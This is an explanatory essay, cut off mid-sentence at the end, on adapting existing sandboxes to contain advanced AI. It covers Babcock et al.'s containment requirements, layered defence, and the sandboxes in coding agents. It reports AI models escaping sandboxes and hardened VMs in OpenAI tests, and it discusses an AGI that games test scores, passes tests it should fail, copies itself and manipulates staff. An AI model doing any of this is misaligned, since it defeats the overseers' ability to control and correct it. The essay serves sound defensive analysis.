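# Adapting existing software sandboxes to contain advanced AI

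## What sandboxes do and what containing an AI requires

A sandbox is software that runs a program while limiting which files, devices and network addresses the program can reach. Web browsers run the code of web pages in sandboxes, cloud companies use them to separate customers who share a computer, and security analysts open malware in them. AI developers now use the same software for agents, which are AI models that act through tools, for example by running commands and editing files.

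Containment, a wider aim than sandboxing, means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside its permitted environment and keeping the tests and logs of it trustworthy. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out what this would take for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that matches people at most mental tasks. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) recommends that researchers adapt existing sandboxes before writing new ones. The value of that advice depends first on how much containment an ordinary sandbox already provides.

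### A script and a password file

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls memory, files, devices and processes. A program can do arithmetic by itself, but for almost anything else it must send the kernel a request, called a system call. Linux system calls include open and read for files, connect for network connections, and ioctl, a catch-all for commands to devices (*syscalls(2)*, Linux manual pages). Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, put the number at about 400, each a possible way to attack the kernel, although most programs need only a small fraction of them. The attack surface of a sandbox is all the code and interfaces that the confined program can reach and might exploit, and it is very large when it includes a whole kernel.

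Suppose an agent has written a script that tries to read /etc/shadow, the file where a Linux computer keeps its users' encrypted passwords. The Linux manual page *shadow(5)* warns that ordinary users must not be able to read this file. Indiana University's *About shadow passwords* explains that many people choose common words as passwords, which an attacker can often crack within a few hours. The script calls open with the file's name, and the kernel compares the script's account with the permissions on the file. The call returns an error for an ordinary account, but for an administrator's account it returns a number that stands for the open file. The script can then call read to copy the contents and connect to send them somewhere. These permissions attach to accounts, so the script can do whatever the person who started it can do.

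A sandbox adds rules for this one program. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes a Linux feature that does this. Whoever starts the script lists the folders it may read, such as the system's programs and one project folder, and the kernel blocks access to the rest, even if the script runs as administrator. Every program that the script starts inherits these rules and can add stricter ones but can't remove any. The kernel can also log each attempt it blocks.

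Seccomp, another Linux feature, filters system calls. Before each call, the kernel runs a small filter that can allow the call, log it, refuse it or kill the program. But the filter receives only the call's number and raw arguments, and for the open call, the filename argument is just the memory address where the name is stored. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, filters cannot follow such addresses, because a program could change the name between the check and the use. Seccomp can therefore stop a script from opening any files, but it cannot block the password file while allowing others. The same document says that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox" and describes it as a component for people building one.

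Other tools let the call succeed but change what the script finds, so the script may well report that it has read the password file without having seen the host computer's passwords. A container is a packaged program with its own view of files and processes, and its /etc/shadow is a separate file from the host's. In a virtual machine, a second kernel opens a file on a simulated disk. With gVisor, Google's open-source sandbox, a program outside the kernel answers the script's calls, and a helper process fetches only files the operator has exposed.

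A sandbox can still fail because the enforcing code has a bug or because the operator set loose rules. Where the host's kernel does the enforcing, gVisor's developers warn that the program is "only one system call away from host compromise". nicolas-dorriere.fr's *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, a copy of a guide by Luis Cardoso, treats enforcement and rules separately, as boundary and policy, and adds a third question, what persists from one run to the next. Policy is easy to neglect. shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026) points out that even the strongest virtual machine does not protect a secret that the script can read and send out over an open internet connection. The usual remedy is an egress allowlist, which names the outside network destinations that the sandbox may contact.

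### Kinds of isolation

In 2017, Babcock and colleagues sorted the available tools into five categories: air gaps, language-based methods, process sandboxes, virtual machines and instruction-level emulation. People who sandbox agents now rely heavily on containers, userspace kernels and microVMs, which had no categories of their own in that list.

| Kind | What holds the program in | Code it can attack | Present-day example |
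|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | No link to outside networks | Everything on the machine itself | A disconnected test cluster |
| Language runtime | The program can call only functions that the host supplies | The runtime and those functions | WebAssembly |
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel refuses certain calls, files or ports | The host's kernel, through permitted calls | Landlock with seccomp |
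| Container | The host's kernel shows the program its own files and processes | Most of the host's kernel | Docker |
| Userspace kernel | A separate program answers system calls | That program, then a small part of the host's kernel | gVisor |
| Virtual machine (VM) | A simulated computer with its own kernel, which processor features separate from the host | Simulated devices and the hypervisor, the software that creates VMs and keeps them apart | QEMU with hardware virtualization |
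| MicroVM | The same, with only a few simulated devices | Less device code, and the hypervisor | Firecracker |
| Instruction-level emulation | Software imitates every processor instruction | The emulator | QEMU in emulation mode |

Sandboxes differ greatly in how much of the host kernel's code they expose. By shayon.dev's count, Docker's default filter blocks 40 to 50 of roughly 340 Linux system calls and passes the rest to the host's kernel, while gVisor itself makes only about 70 kinds of call to that kernel. Amazon developed Firecracker (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, *Firecracker*, 2020) because it needed virtual machines that start quickly. *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (Amazon Science, 2020) describes the aim as combining the security of a virtual machine with the speed and efficiency of a container.

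The rows are not ranked. Emulation can be less secure than it sounds. Malware analysts use it, although it is much slower, but QEMU's *Security* tells users not to rely on its emulation mode for isolation, because programmers wrote much of that code without security in mind. The QEMU project promises isolation only when QEMU uses the processor's virtualization features, and then only for listed types of simulated machine. An operator therefore can't tell how well a program is isolated just from knowing that it "runs in QEMU". For similar reasons, the 2017 guidelines recommend defence in depth, the use of several different barriers so that a flaw in one does not open the whole system. Babcock and colleagues prefer to combine tools from different categories, because tools in the same category tend to share weaknesses.

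### Who the attacker is

A threat model describes who or what might attack, what abilities the attacker has, and what the defender must protect. People who build ordinary sandboxes plan for programs that may be hostile. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, follow the rule "Assume sandboxed code is malicious code", and Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* covers an attacker who already runs their own code inside the sandbox. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the Firecracker team treated customers' programs as both "sacred" and "malicious", meaning that the team had to leave them untouched and also defend against them. gVisor's *Security Model* concerns untrusted programs that exploit bugs in the kernel.

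These tools already have to deal with malicious programs, but they protect what lies outside the sandbox: the user's files, the host and other customers on the same machine. What happens inside is mostly left to the program's owner. If a guest, the system inside a virtual machine, uses its administrator rights to crash that machine, QEMU's developers consider the damage self-inflicted and do not treat the bug as a security flaw. That rule is sensible for cloud hosting but poor for an experiment, because the experimenter also needs the inside of the sandbox to stay intact.

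Babcock and colleagues consider experiments, and in their main example an AGI learns to get the highest possible score at Super Mario Brothers. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number the score field can hold. A capable system could find the same bugs and treat them like any other feature of its world. If the software around the game stores scores in a larger field, a still higher score is possible, so the system has reason to look for bugs in that software too. The danger arises without anyone writing malware, from the combination of a goal, a scoring rule and a computer with flaws.

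They also inferred what many such systems would want. An AGI that knows it is being tested would probably want to pass, even if it lacks the property the test measures. It would also want to control the test environment and gain influence outside it, for instance by copying itself to other computers. It would look for unknown security vulnerabilities because they would help with all its other goals. Developers need tests to learn whether a system is dangerous, but a dangerous system could first do harm during those tests. The 2017 guidelines match abilities to escape routes. A system skilled at hacking could escape through software flaws, and one skilled in technology could use side channels, which leak information through timing, power use or radio emissions. A system skilled at manipulation could escape by influencing staff, which no sandbox can prevent.

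This argument was not based on any observed system. It relied on the "AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to seek self-preservation and resources. Babcock and colleagues allowed that the thesis might be false and used it as an upper bound on the difficulty. That is fair as long as the burden of preparing for the worst case is also counted, which they did by defining three grades of containment. Light containment takes developers about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment brings noticeable losses in speed or convenience, and heavy containment severely hinders the work or the usefulness of the AI. They classed process sandboxes, virtual machines and firewalls as light, and thought light measures unlikely to hold a superintelligence.

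They also saw one advantage for the defender. Researchers choose an AI's training data, so they can leave out the details of its confinement. Little of that advantage remains today, because models are trained on vast amounts of public text, very likely including the manuals for these sandboxes.

### What the 2016 paper required

In the 2016 paper, an "AGI container" is an addition to the software an AGI runs on that keeps the AGI from breaking rules its developers rely on. It is unrelated to Docker's containers. Babcock and colleagues start from an ideal in which the AGI is a series of pure, deterministic function calls, so the same inputs always give the same output and nothing else in the world changes. Each of their six requirements rules out a way of departing from this ideal.

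**No unintended channels.** Developers should know everything that the system can read from or write to. Internet access is the obvious channel, but the paper also lists radio interference, deleted files that remain in a disk's free space, and information that survives from one test to the next. Ordinary sandboxes are meant to do much of this. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, for example, counts it as a failure if a program reads host files it isn't allowed to read or sends out data in violation of the configuration. But gVisor's developers leave leaks through the hardware to the host system and processor makers.

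**Accurate logs.** The AGI should have no control over the records of its own operation, and a programmer who inspects it with a debugger should see the computation that actually took place. A sandbox can accurately record a program's calls because the kernel or hypervisor writes the record from outside the program. It does not verify what the program computes or reports about itself. gVisor's developers warn against confusing it with tools that add integrity checks.

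**Reliable checks** are tripwires that shut the system down when something looks wrong, and that the AGI can neither remove nor study in detail. Babcock and colleagues later distinguished two kinds. A technical tripwire reacts to events such as code running in the wrong place. Seccomp's option of killing a program when it makes a forbidden call is a simple example. A semantic tripwire reacts to the content of the AI's plans, such as a plan to deceive its developers. Ordinary sandboxes do not attempt semantic checks because they have no access to anything one could call a plan.

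**Reproducibility.** A developer should be able to add measuring code, rerun the system on the same inputs and get the same result. All randomness should therefore come from a known seed. Common sandboxes are not designed for this. gVisor, for example, does not restrict how a program uses the processor, so parallel parts of the program can finish in a different order on each run. Two runs started from the same virtual machine snapshot begin in the same state but may still proceed differently.

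**Secure reset.** After a test, the hardware should return to a pristine state, and the AGI should never get device access that would let it rewrite firmware, the software built into a device. Deleting a virtual machine resets the simulated computer well enough, but the physical one is harder to reset. *The AGI Containment Problem*, 2016 slides from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists malware that survives in graphics processors, USB devices and disk controllers.

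**Isolation between tests.** Experiments that share hardware should not be able to exchange messages. Cloud companies already isolate customers who share hardware, but mainly to stop one from spying on another. Two copies of the same AI might both try to communicate, and a leak is easier to use when the sender and receiver cooperate.

Ordinary sandboxes largely meet the requirements for channels and separation, partly meet those for reset and technical tripwires, and do very little to ensure reproducibility or the truth of what the program reports about itself. An air gap does no better on the last two. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no software that met all six requirements, but they believed that existing techniques plus a small number of new components could meet them.

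The slides from MIRI put a seventh item at the top of the list, that the container runs only the code you want, in the places you want. One can imagine a list of approved code for a game-playing program, but people use coding agents to write and run new programs.

### What goes into the sandbox

That seventh item shows how far the target of containment has shifted. The early papers focused on confining the model's own computation, which runs on the developers' servers. They therefore discussed the programming language of the AI itself and bugs in machine learning libraries. An AGI built from two components, they suggested, might exploit a memory error in one of them "by thinking certain thoughts". They also described a cluster of machines, cut off from the internet, with a trusted enforcer running beside an untrusted AGI process on each machine.

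Most tools of 2025 and 2026 confine something other than the model. In one arrangement, the model runs on its provider's servers and only the code the agent wants to run goes into a sandbox. The script that looked for the password file, for example, runs in a container or a microVM, and its output goes back to the model as text. Services that run AI-written code for many customers work this way, and so do training systems that score such code. The threat is still code that may be hostile, so shayon.dev recommends gVisor or microVMs.

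In the other arrangement, the whole agent runs on a developer's own computer, which also holds private keys, mail and unfinished projects. Docker offers a virtual machine for this, where the agent can freely install packages and build software. Its web traffic can leave only through a proxy, a relay program on the host that checks each request. Two coding agents, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI, instead use the operating system's own file and network restrictions. According to shayon.dev, the threat model here is milder, with an assistant that is mostly helpful but sometimes careless or confused, and that might read credentials or write outside the project.

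These differences change what is needed to meet the 2016 requirements. When only the code is in the sandbox, the record of what the model wrote can stay on servers that the code cannot reach, so one part of honest logging takes almost no extra work. When the whole agent is inside, its log may be stored where the commands it runs could alter it. The sandbox does not surround the model in either case. An "escape" then means that the agent's commands reached files or machines that the operator meant to close off, while the model kept running where it always had. Running a script in a virtual machine also does not make the model's answers reproducible or stop it from behaving deceptively in tests.

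In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) thinks that off-the-shelf tools may be enough for coding agents on a developer's machine. But for evaluations of a model's hacking skills, he wants a system of controls and monitoring around the sandbox.

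## The argument for adapting what exists

In the 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues wrote that many sandboxing tools already exist, so writing another from scratch "is likely to be premature". They advised researchers to find existing tools, try to adapt them to the threats that an AI poses, and analyze them with those threats in mind. James Babcock had raised the idea a year earlier, on 2 June 2016, in a talk at MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*. His slides end with five projects that people could start at once, one of which is to automate configuring off-the-shelf software into "boxes". The other four are tools that control which code may run, hardened versions of common machine learning libraries, red-team exercises (in which testers play the attacker), and hardened debuggers. So Babcock and colleagues expected from the start to write some new software,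 but they wanted to avoid writing a new sandbox.

### From many tools to "premature"

The 2017 sentence contains only one reason, the number of existing tools. That reason is weak by itself, because a large supply of unsuitable tools wouldn't make a suitable one unnecessary. Two stronger reasons appear in other parts of the paper. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Many sandboxing tools already exist.
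2. Security software becomes trustworthy only through time and review by many independent experts.
3. Researchers will drop or break containment that gets in the way of their work.
4. A sandbox written from scratch would begin with no outside review and might not work with the software that researchers use. Writing one now is therefore premature.

The point about review rests on Schneier's Law, a saying among security engineers that anyone can design a system that they themselves can't break. A designer's failure to break their own work proves little, so outsiders have to try, and that takes years, which old tools have already had. But Babcock and colleagues used this point mainly to argue for starting work on containment early, while AGI might still be decades away. That is hard to reconcile with calling a purpose-built sandbox "premature". If such a sandbox needs ten years of review, a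 team that expects to want one should start writing it now. The two positions are compatible if adapting old tools is the fastest way to learn what a new one would need. Babcock and colleagues came close to this view when they wrote that some security improvements might require deeper changes than bug fixes, and that researchers who found this out early could still influence the next generation of software.

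Babcock and colleagues feared that researchers might tolerate a containment system only up to a point, then break something critical to get around a limitation. They expected this to happen if the system clashed with the researchers' usual tools and libraries, or if it was too tedious to configure. Current habits seem to support this concern. According to *SideKernel* (2026), which presents a sandbox for coding agents on Apple computers, many such sandboxes are available, but anecdotal evidence suggests that most users of coding agents run none.

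Even if it is right, it gives only limited support for reuse, because existing tools can be the tiresome ones. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) object that containers and microVMs bring extra privileges, start-up delays and system images to manage, so they wrote their own sandbox. Sandlock still relies on the Linux kernel to enforce fixed rules on files, networks and system calls, but adds a small supervisor for decisions that depend on what the program does as it runs. It could be called either a new sandbox or an adaptation of old ones. The 2017 advice makes most sense if "from scratch" refers to the code that enforces the rules, in which case a project like Sandlock mostly follows it.

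"Premature" is also a much weaker claim than "never". It is a judgement about timing that would no longer hold if serious attempts at adaptation failed or if outside review became much faster.

### What the authors conceded

Babcock and colleagues had a low opinion of the tools they recommended. None of the sandboxes had been built with an AI attacker in mind, and many fit poorly with how people develop AI. They searched a public database of vulnerabilities and found that every major product they checked had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. The rate at which new flaws were being discovered suggested that many more remained. They thought people could probably find and fix all the flaws that humans are capable of finding, but they saw no reason to believe that any of these products would ever contain a smarter-than-human system.

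Existing sandboxes still have flaws. In July 2026, the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim disclosed a flaw in KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, that could let an attacker escape a virtual machine. The flaw had existed for 16 years, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026).

Existing sandboxes may be the best place to start despite their flaws, since a new sandbox would have flaws too and people would know less about them. But the existing ones may still be inadequate for containing advanced AI.

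One objection to adapting existing tools is that general-purpose software contains code an AI sandbox doesn't need, and all of it is attack surface. Babcock and colleagues partly anticipated this when they told researchers to consider a tool's complexity and history of vulnerabilities before deciding which interfaces to expose. Adapting a tool can also mean removing or blocking unneeded code, as with Firecracker's short list of simulated devices or a seccomp filter. But a filter doesn't shrink the kernel behind it, and some designers would rather build something new, such as Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for AI models.

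Babcock and colleagues also predicted two practical difficulties. The main one was running an AGI on a cluster, because existing sandboxes confine a program on one machine. They therefore thought most of the tools would prove unsuitable or need a lot of careful adaptation. The other difficulty was graphics processors, the chips that do most of AI's arithmetic. Programs that use these chips need more privileges than ordinary programs, and the driver software is complicated and has direct access to hardware. They weren't sure how to solve this, but suggested checking and limiting the requests that reach the chip, or modifying open-source drivers. Both difficulties arise mainly when running the model itself. A short script written by a coding agent often needs neither a cluster nor a graphics processor, which is probably one reason existing sandboxes have been reused more for agents than for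 models.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

How much these weaknesses matter depends on what system the sandbox has to contain. The light, medium and heavy grades rank the burden on developers, and each also suits a different kind of system.

Heavy containment is for a system that might be superintelligent. Developers must assume that the system can carry out any theoretically possible attack, so they need strong theoretical grounds for believing that it cannot escape. One method is to let the system answer only a few yes-or-no questions and to shuffle the answers before anyone reads them, which leaves no room for a manipulative message. Another is homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data so that no one can understand the intermediate steps without the key.

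Medium containment is for researchers who know their system may be near human level. Babcock and colleagues thought responsible groups would accept extra costs if these stayed within the same order of magnitude. Their examples of such measures include specialized hardware, instruction-level emulation, keeping the AI from gathering information about its researchers between runs, and live supervision from outside, which staff test with drills.

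Light containment is for groups that don't have an AGI yet and will use containment only if it is simple and convenient. It only needs to hold a surprisingly capable system until its developers notice that they have made a breakthrough.

The case for reuse applies mainly to the light and medium grades. The virtual machines, firewalls and process sandboxes on the light list are available today, and emulators cover part of the medium list. Heavy containment requires something close to a proof, which patching cannot supply for a general-purpose hypervisor. Babcock and colleagues also doubted that competing groups would adopt heavy containment, because any group that did would fall behind. Still, they imagined each grade using a subset of the layers in the next. Adapted tools could therefore also serve in a heavy system, although the system's guarantee would have to come from something else.

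A tool's grade can change. Suppose a sandbox is reliable and doesn't slow programs down, but doesn't run the software that researchers prefer. Babcock and colleagues would call its burden medium until somebody fixes the compatibility problem, and light afterwards. Much of the work of adaptation is moving tools from medium to light, so that people who would never accept a medium burden can use the stronger barrier.

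The scheme assumes that developers will move up a grade as their systems become more capable. They have not done this very consistently. Most coding agents that run in a sandbox at all have what would count as light containment under the 2017 guidelines, even though the strongest models can already find serious flaws in operating systems.

### Why the layers should differ

Babcock and colleagues described defence in depth as nested layers, in which the AI can attack an outer layer only after breaking every layer inside it.

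Some invented numbers show why they wanted tools of different kinds. Suppose three barriers each fail against one attack in ten, independently of one another. Then one attack in a thousand gets through all three. Now suppose the barriers are a set of Landlock rules, a seccomp filter and a container, all enforced by the same kernel. Each still fails one time in ten, but half of those failures come from kernel flaws that defeat all three together. Slightly more than one attack in twenty now gets through, about fifty times as many as before. A fourth barrier in the same kernel would hardly reduce that number.

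Real tools do somewhat better than this, because a seccomp filter can block the system call an attacker would use to reach the kernel's flaw. But different kinds of tools are not always independent. A virtual machine may run Linux on a Linux host, so both kernels can contain the same flaw. QEMU and Firecracker are separate programs, but both can use KVM, in which case replacing one with the other leaves any KVM flaw in place.

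The calculation also treats an attack as a single event, whereas a program can try again. With the same invented odds and independent tries, an attacker that keeps every layer it has broken needs ten tries per layer on average, or thirty in all. If it must start over from the first layer after any failure, it needs a thousand runs on average. This is why Babcock and colleagues wanted to combine layers with intrusion detection. An alarm that stops the system after a failed attempt keeps an AI from accumulating progress and gives the developers a chance to shut the experiment down for good.

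### Anthropic's version of the argument

The 2017 paper argued from what would probably happen to new security software. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) draws a similar lesson from what went wrong in three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in gVisor containers on Anthropic's servers. Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's own computer and relies on sandboxing tools for that computer's operating system. Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine using the operating system vendor's hypervisor.

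Anthropic's engineers found the hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor dependable. The failures came in components Anthropic had written itself, such as a proxy that enforced an egress allowlist and start-up code in Claude Code that processed a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project. The engineers drew the rule "Be wary of custom components", reasoning that established hypervisors, system call filters and container software have survived more attacks than anything a product team will build.

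In 2017, Babcock and colleagues compared old barriers with new ones, but they didn't consider custom parts attached to old barriers, such as those that failed at Anthropic. Anyone who adapts a sandbox has to write such parts to control which files it shares and which requests it lets through. Reusing a sandbox therefore leaves a developer with less unreviewed code, but still some, and makes it clearer where to look for mistakes. Before launching claude.ai, Anthropic concentrated its review on the newer pieces around gVisor and seccomp.

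It is less clear how far the record supports the rule. The standard parts and the custom parts had different jobs. A hypervisor keeps a guest out of the host's memory, which is the same task for every customer, so other people's experience carries over. A proxy enforces a policy about one product's traffic, and nobody outside Anthropic could have spent years testing that policy. An off-the-shelf proxy with the same policy might have failed in the same way. Attackers also tend to use the easiest route. While the custom parts are weak, few attackers have reason to target the hypervisor, and its clean record partly reflects that.

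The sample is also small. If a standard component had an even chance of failing in each of three products, it would still get through all three without a failure one time in eight. Anthropic reports having seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task, so the clean record may not extend to every sandbox the company has run.

OpenAI has had a worse experience. In July 2026, models in a security test got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and a ready-made product from another company was among the parts that failed, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company's upgrades proved insufficient and that agents left a sandbox again in September. The ready-made product that failed in July was supporting software, not a sandbox, so its failure doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim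 about hypervisors and filters. It does count against the cruder rule that bought software is safer than homemade software. A result from October bears more directly on Anthropic's claim. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the company's strongest models escaped hardened virtual machines when it had the models attack its own containment.

### How much a long record is worth

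Both versions of the argument use a program's survival under attack as evidence of its security. If skilled people have attacked a program for fifteen years and it still holds, it probably has few flaws that such people can find with the effort and money they are willing to spend. Its survival is much weaker evidence of security against an attacker who is more patient or needs less effort or money for each attempt.

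AI models have lowered that price sharply. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described an automated search of the Linux kernel, which is probably among the most closely examined programs. One run confirmed 948 flaws that could give an ordinary user administrator rights, and it drafted a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. In the same month, Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) described a flaw that an internal research model helped find in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. Another Anthropic model, Mythos, found a flaw in a production hypervisor, according to VentureBeat. Anthropic announced Mythos about a month before it published its rule about custom components.

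A tool's age is poor evidence that it is safe against capable models. It may still be decent evidence that the tool is safer than a new one, because new code has flaws too, and nobody has yet removed even the ones that are easy to find. This comparison is most reliable between programs of similar size and purpose. A new sandbox with a hundredth of the code might start with fewer flaws than a twenty-year-old one still has.

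Cheap automated review both strengthens and weakens the argument for adapting existing tools. It favors shared tools because a search that one company pays for can improve Linux for everyone, whereas a private sandbox gets only the searches its owner pays for. The benefit can be slow to arrive, though, and Anthropic expected that the firmware fix might take months to reach machines in use. Cheap review also undermines the claim that a new sandbox must wait years for scrutiny, because a laboratory with strong models could search its own new code thoroughly before using it. It is hard to say how thorough that search would be, since OpenAI also found that stronger models find more flaws, and next year's best model may find flaws in a sandbox that today's has cleared.

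If most laboratories rely on KVM, one unknown flaw in it exposes all of them at once, and a model can study its public source code. A secret sandbox would avoid this problem but lose outside review, which is the main reason to prefer existing tools.

Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Airlock* and conclude that current isolation mechanisms are insufficient against agents. They point to agents that escaped containers and virtual machines through misconfigurations as well as bugs. Only the bugs are a reason to avoid old code, because people can misconfigure a new sandbox just as easily. Their design places the software that supervises an agent in a separate virtual machine, which the processor's hardware protects even from the host. They did not write this software from scratch but adapted OpenShell, an existing Nvidia program that uses seccomp and Landlock.

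### Barriers that do not fit together

Stacking separately built tools creates its own problem. In *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, Pittman, Espinoza and Crosby (2018) reviewed the containment literature, including both papers by Babcock and colleagues, and warned of "stovepiping", or building components separately without integrating them. They argued that it concentrates risk, keeps the components from sharing information and leaves uncontrolled pockets through which an AGI might escape. They did not test a containment system, and their case rests largely on an analogy with antivirus software and a loose use of equilibrium from game theory, though the worry about uncontrolled pockets doesn't depend on either.

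Tools that each work correctly can leave a blind spot when combined, and Anthropic ran into a mild case of this with Claude Cowork. Many companies install software that watches staff computers for signs of an attack. Their security teams asked why this software could not monitor Claude Cowork. The virtual machine that kept Claude in also kept the monitoring software out. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic admits that this is not the same as live monitoring. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a sandbox gives full protection only if it covers every relevant effect of a program. An agent that can call a helper tool outside the sandbox has a way around it, however strong the sandbox is.

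Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, read 39 papers from 2023 to 2026 and found that researchers who study isolation and those who study access permissions almost never test their methods against each other on a shared benchmark. One of the papers examined 1,709 lists of forbidden commands that programmers had published on GitHub. Between 69% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass. Rashidi found no paper on isolation that retested its own defence under such conditions. Someone assembling a sandbox from published parts therefore has little evidence about how the parts behave in combination.

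The stovepiping critique seems to conflict with defence in depth. Pittman and colleagues want unified mechanisms, while OpenAI, after its July incident, called for several overlapping and independent controls for every security objective. A fully unified system would bring back the shared failures that layers are meant to prevent. The conflict eases if the barriers run on different code, so that one flaw doesn't disable them all, and somebody checks that together they cover every path and that their warnings reach the same people. The developers of the individual tools cannot do this check, because the gaps exist only in the assembled system. Red-team exercises, already on Babcock's list in 2016, are one way to look for those gaps. OpenAI now recommends having AI agents attack a production environment continuously, since a gap can open when several seemingly unrelated changes add up over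 days or weeks.

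## Sandboxes that share the computer's operating system

The sandboxes built into coding agents are mostly process sandboxes, which Babcock and colleagues graded as light containment. *SideKernel* lists those of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini and Grok Build among the products that don't use a separate kernel. In 2017, Babcock and colleagues described a process sandbox as starting a process, then having the operating system disable most of the system's functions for that process before any risky code runs. Their examples were seccomp, Chrome's sandbox and Capsicum, a similar feature of the FreeBSD operating system. Agents still use seccomp, but they rely more on features that control which files and networks a program can see.

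### How the kernel confines a program and its children

A namespace is a private version of something that the kernel normally shows to every program, such as the folder tree, the list of running processes or the network. A program in an empty network namespace has no network to connect to. Bubblewrap, a small open-source Linux tool, creates namespaces without administrator rights and starts a program inside them. Containers also use namespaces, but bubblewrap doesn't need a system image because it can build the program's folder tree from the host's own files.

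OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* describes how Codex uses bubblewrap. For each command, a helper program does the following:

1. It presents the computer's whole file system as read-only.
2. It mounts the project folder again on top, this time as writable.
3. It mounts a few subfolders of the project again as read-only, including .git, which holds the project's history, and .codex, which holds settings for the agent.
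4. It gives the command its own list of processes and users and, if the operator has not allowed network access, an empty network.
5. It sets a flag that stops the command from gaining rights by starting a more privileged program, and it adds a seccomp filter that restricts network calls.
6. It starts the command.

When rules overlap, the rule for the more specific path applies. An operator can therefore make a project writable, hide one folder inside it and restore access to a subfolder of the hidden folder. Every process the command starts inherits the same namespaces and filter and cannot remove them, so a test runner that launches forty helper processes needs no extra rules.

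Landlock restricts what a program can do without changing the program's view of the computer. It first covered only files. Later versions added rules for TCP ports (the numbered endpoints of most network connections), and then limits on sending signals and making some local connections to processes outside the sandbox. Landlock rules grant access to a folder and everything beneath it, so it is awkward to make a folder read-only inside a writable one.

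On Apple computers, Seatbelt does the same with a profile, a list of rules that whoever starts the program supplies. The macOS kernel checks the program's operations against these rules, which can cover files, network connections and Apple Events, the messages that one Mac application uses to control another. Without rules on Apple Events, a confined program could use them to make an unconfined application act for it.

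### A test run in Claude Code

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a programmer turns it on and uses its "auto-allow" mode, Claude Code can normally start running a project's tests without a permission prompt.

The tests can read almost anything that the programmer can read. They cannot read the system's password file, because the account's ordinary permissions still apply, but they can read the programmer's private keys unless someone has listed them as forbidden. This permissive default saves the programmer from listing every library and compiler that a test might load, but it leaves the network rules as the main protection for those keys.

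Writing is much more limited. The tests can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the programmer has added. If a test tries to save a cache elsewhere in the home folder, the kernel blocks the write and the test receives an ordinary error, which on Linux reads "Read-only file system". Some files inside the project are also write-protected, including Claude Code's settings, the scripts that Git runs automatically and the command line's start-up files, because a command that could edit them could loosen its own restrictions for the next run. The user can't exempt any of these files and can remove the protection only by turning off file isolation altogether.

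Sandboxed programs can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. If a test contacts a new address, the command waits while the user or, in some modes, the software decides whether to allow the connection. Tests that use a database can fail even when they're safe, because most database drivers ignore the settings that point programs to the proxy and so can't connect even to an approved address. On Linux, a sandboxed test also can't directly reach a database that runs on the same computer outside the sandbox.

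When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude receives the error and may try the command again outside the sandbox. In the standard mode, the user must approve the retry. In "auto" mode a second model reviews the command, and in the mode that bypasses permission checks the retry runs without a prompt. A rule that already allows the command also allows the retry. A firm boundary requires disabling these retries and changing the default that lets Claude Code run commands unconfined when the sandbox can't start.

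Anthropic's engineers contrast this arrangement with the first version of Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine had no outside process authorized to grant exceptions. In Claude Code, a tired user or a misleading instruction can cause a command to be exempted from the sandbox, even when the kernel enforces every rule correctly.

### Codex on three operating systems

Codex has similar default rules, and its sandbox is on from the start. Commands can read nearly everything and write to the project but have no network access. OpenAI's *Sandbox* specifies that package managers and test runners inherit these limits. The two products differ most on Windows.

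| Platform | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt, through Apple's sandbox-exec program |
| Linux | Bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as an older fallback |
| Linux inside Windows (WSL2) | Same as Linux | Same as Linux |
| Windows itself | No sandbox | Restricted process tokens, file permissions, separate user accounts and firewall rules |

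Codex's Linux sandbox has changed. In November 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that it used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to control network access. Codex moved to bubblewrap in version 0.115, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI probably switched partly to support nested rules, since Codex still refuses to fall back to Landlock for policies that need them. The switch broke Codex on some Ubuntu computers because Ubuntu's security rules blocked the copy of bubblewrap that OpenAI had bundled, though they allowed Ubuntu's own copy. OpenAI then made Codex prefer the system's copy. Bubblewrap itself was fine, but it relied partly on Ubuntu's configuration, which OpenAI could not bundle.

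Windows had no ready equivalent. OpenAI's account comes from Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an engineer who joined the Codex team in September 2025. At that time Windows users had to approve nearly every command or let Codex do anything. Wiesen examined three existing features and rejected them all:

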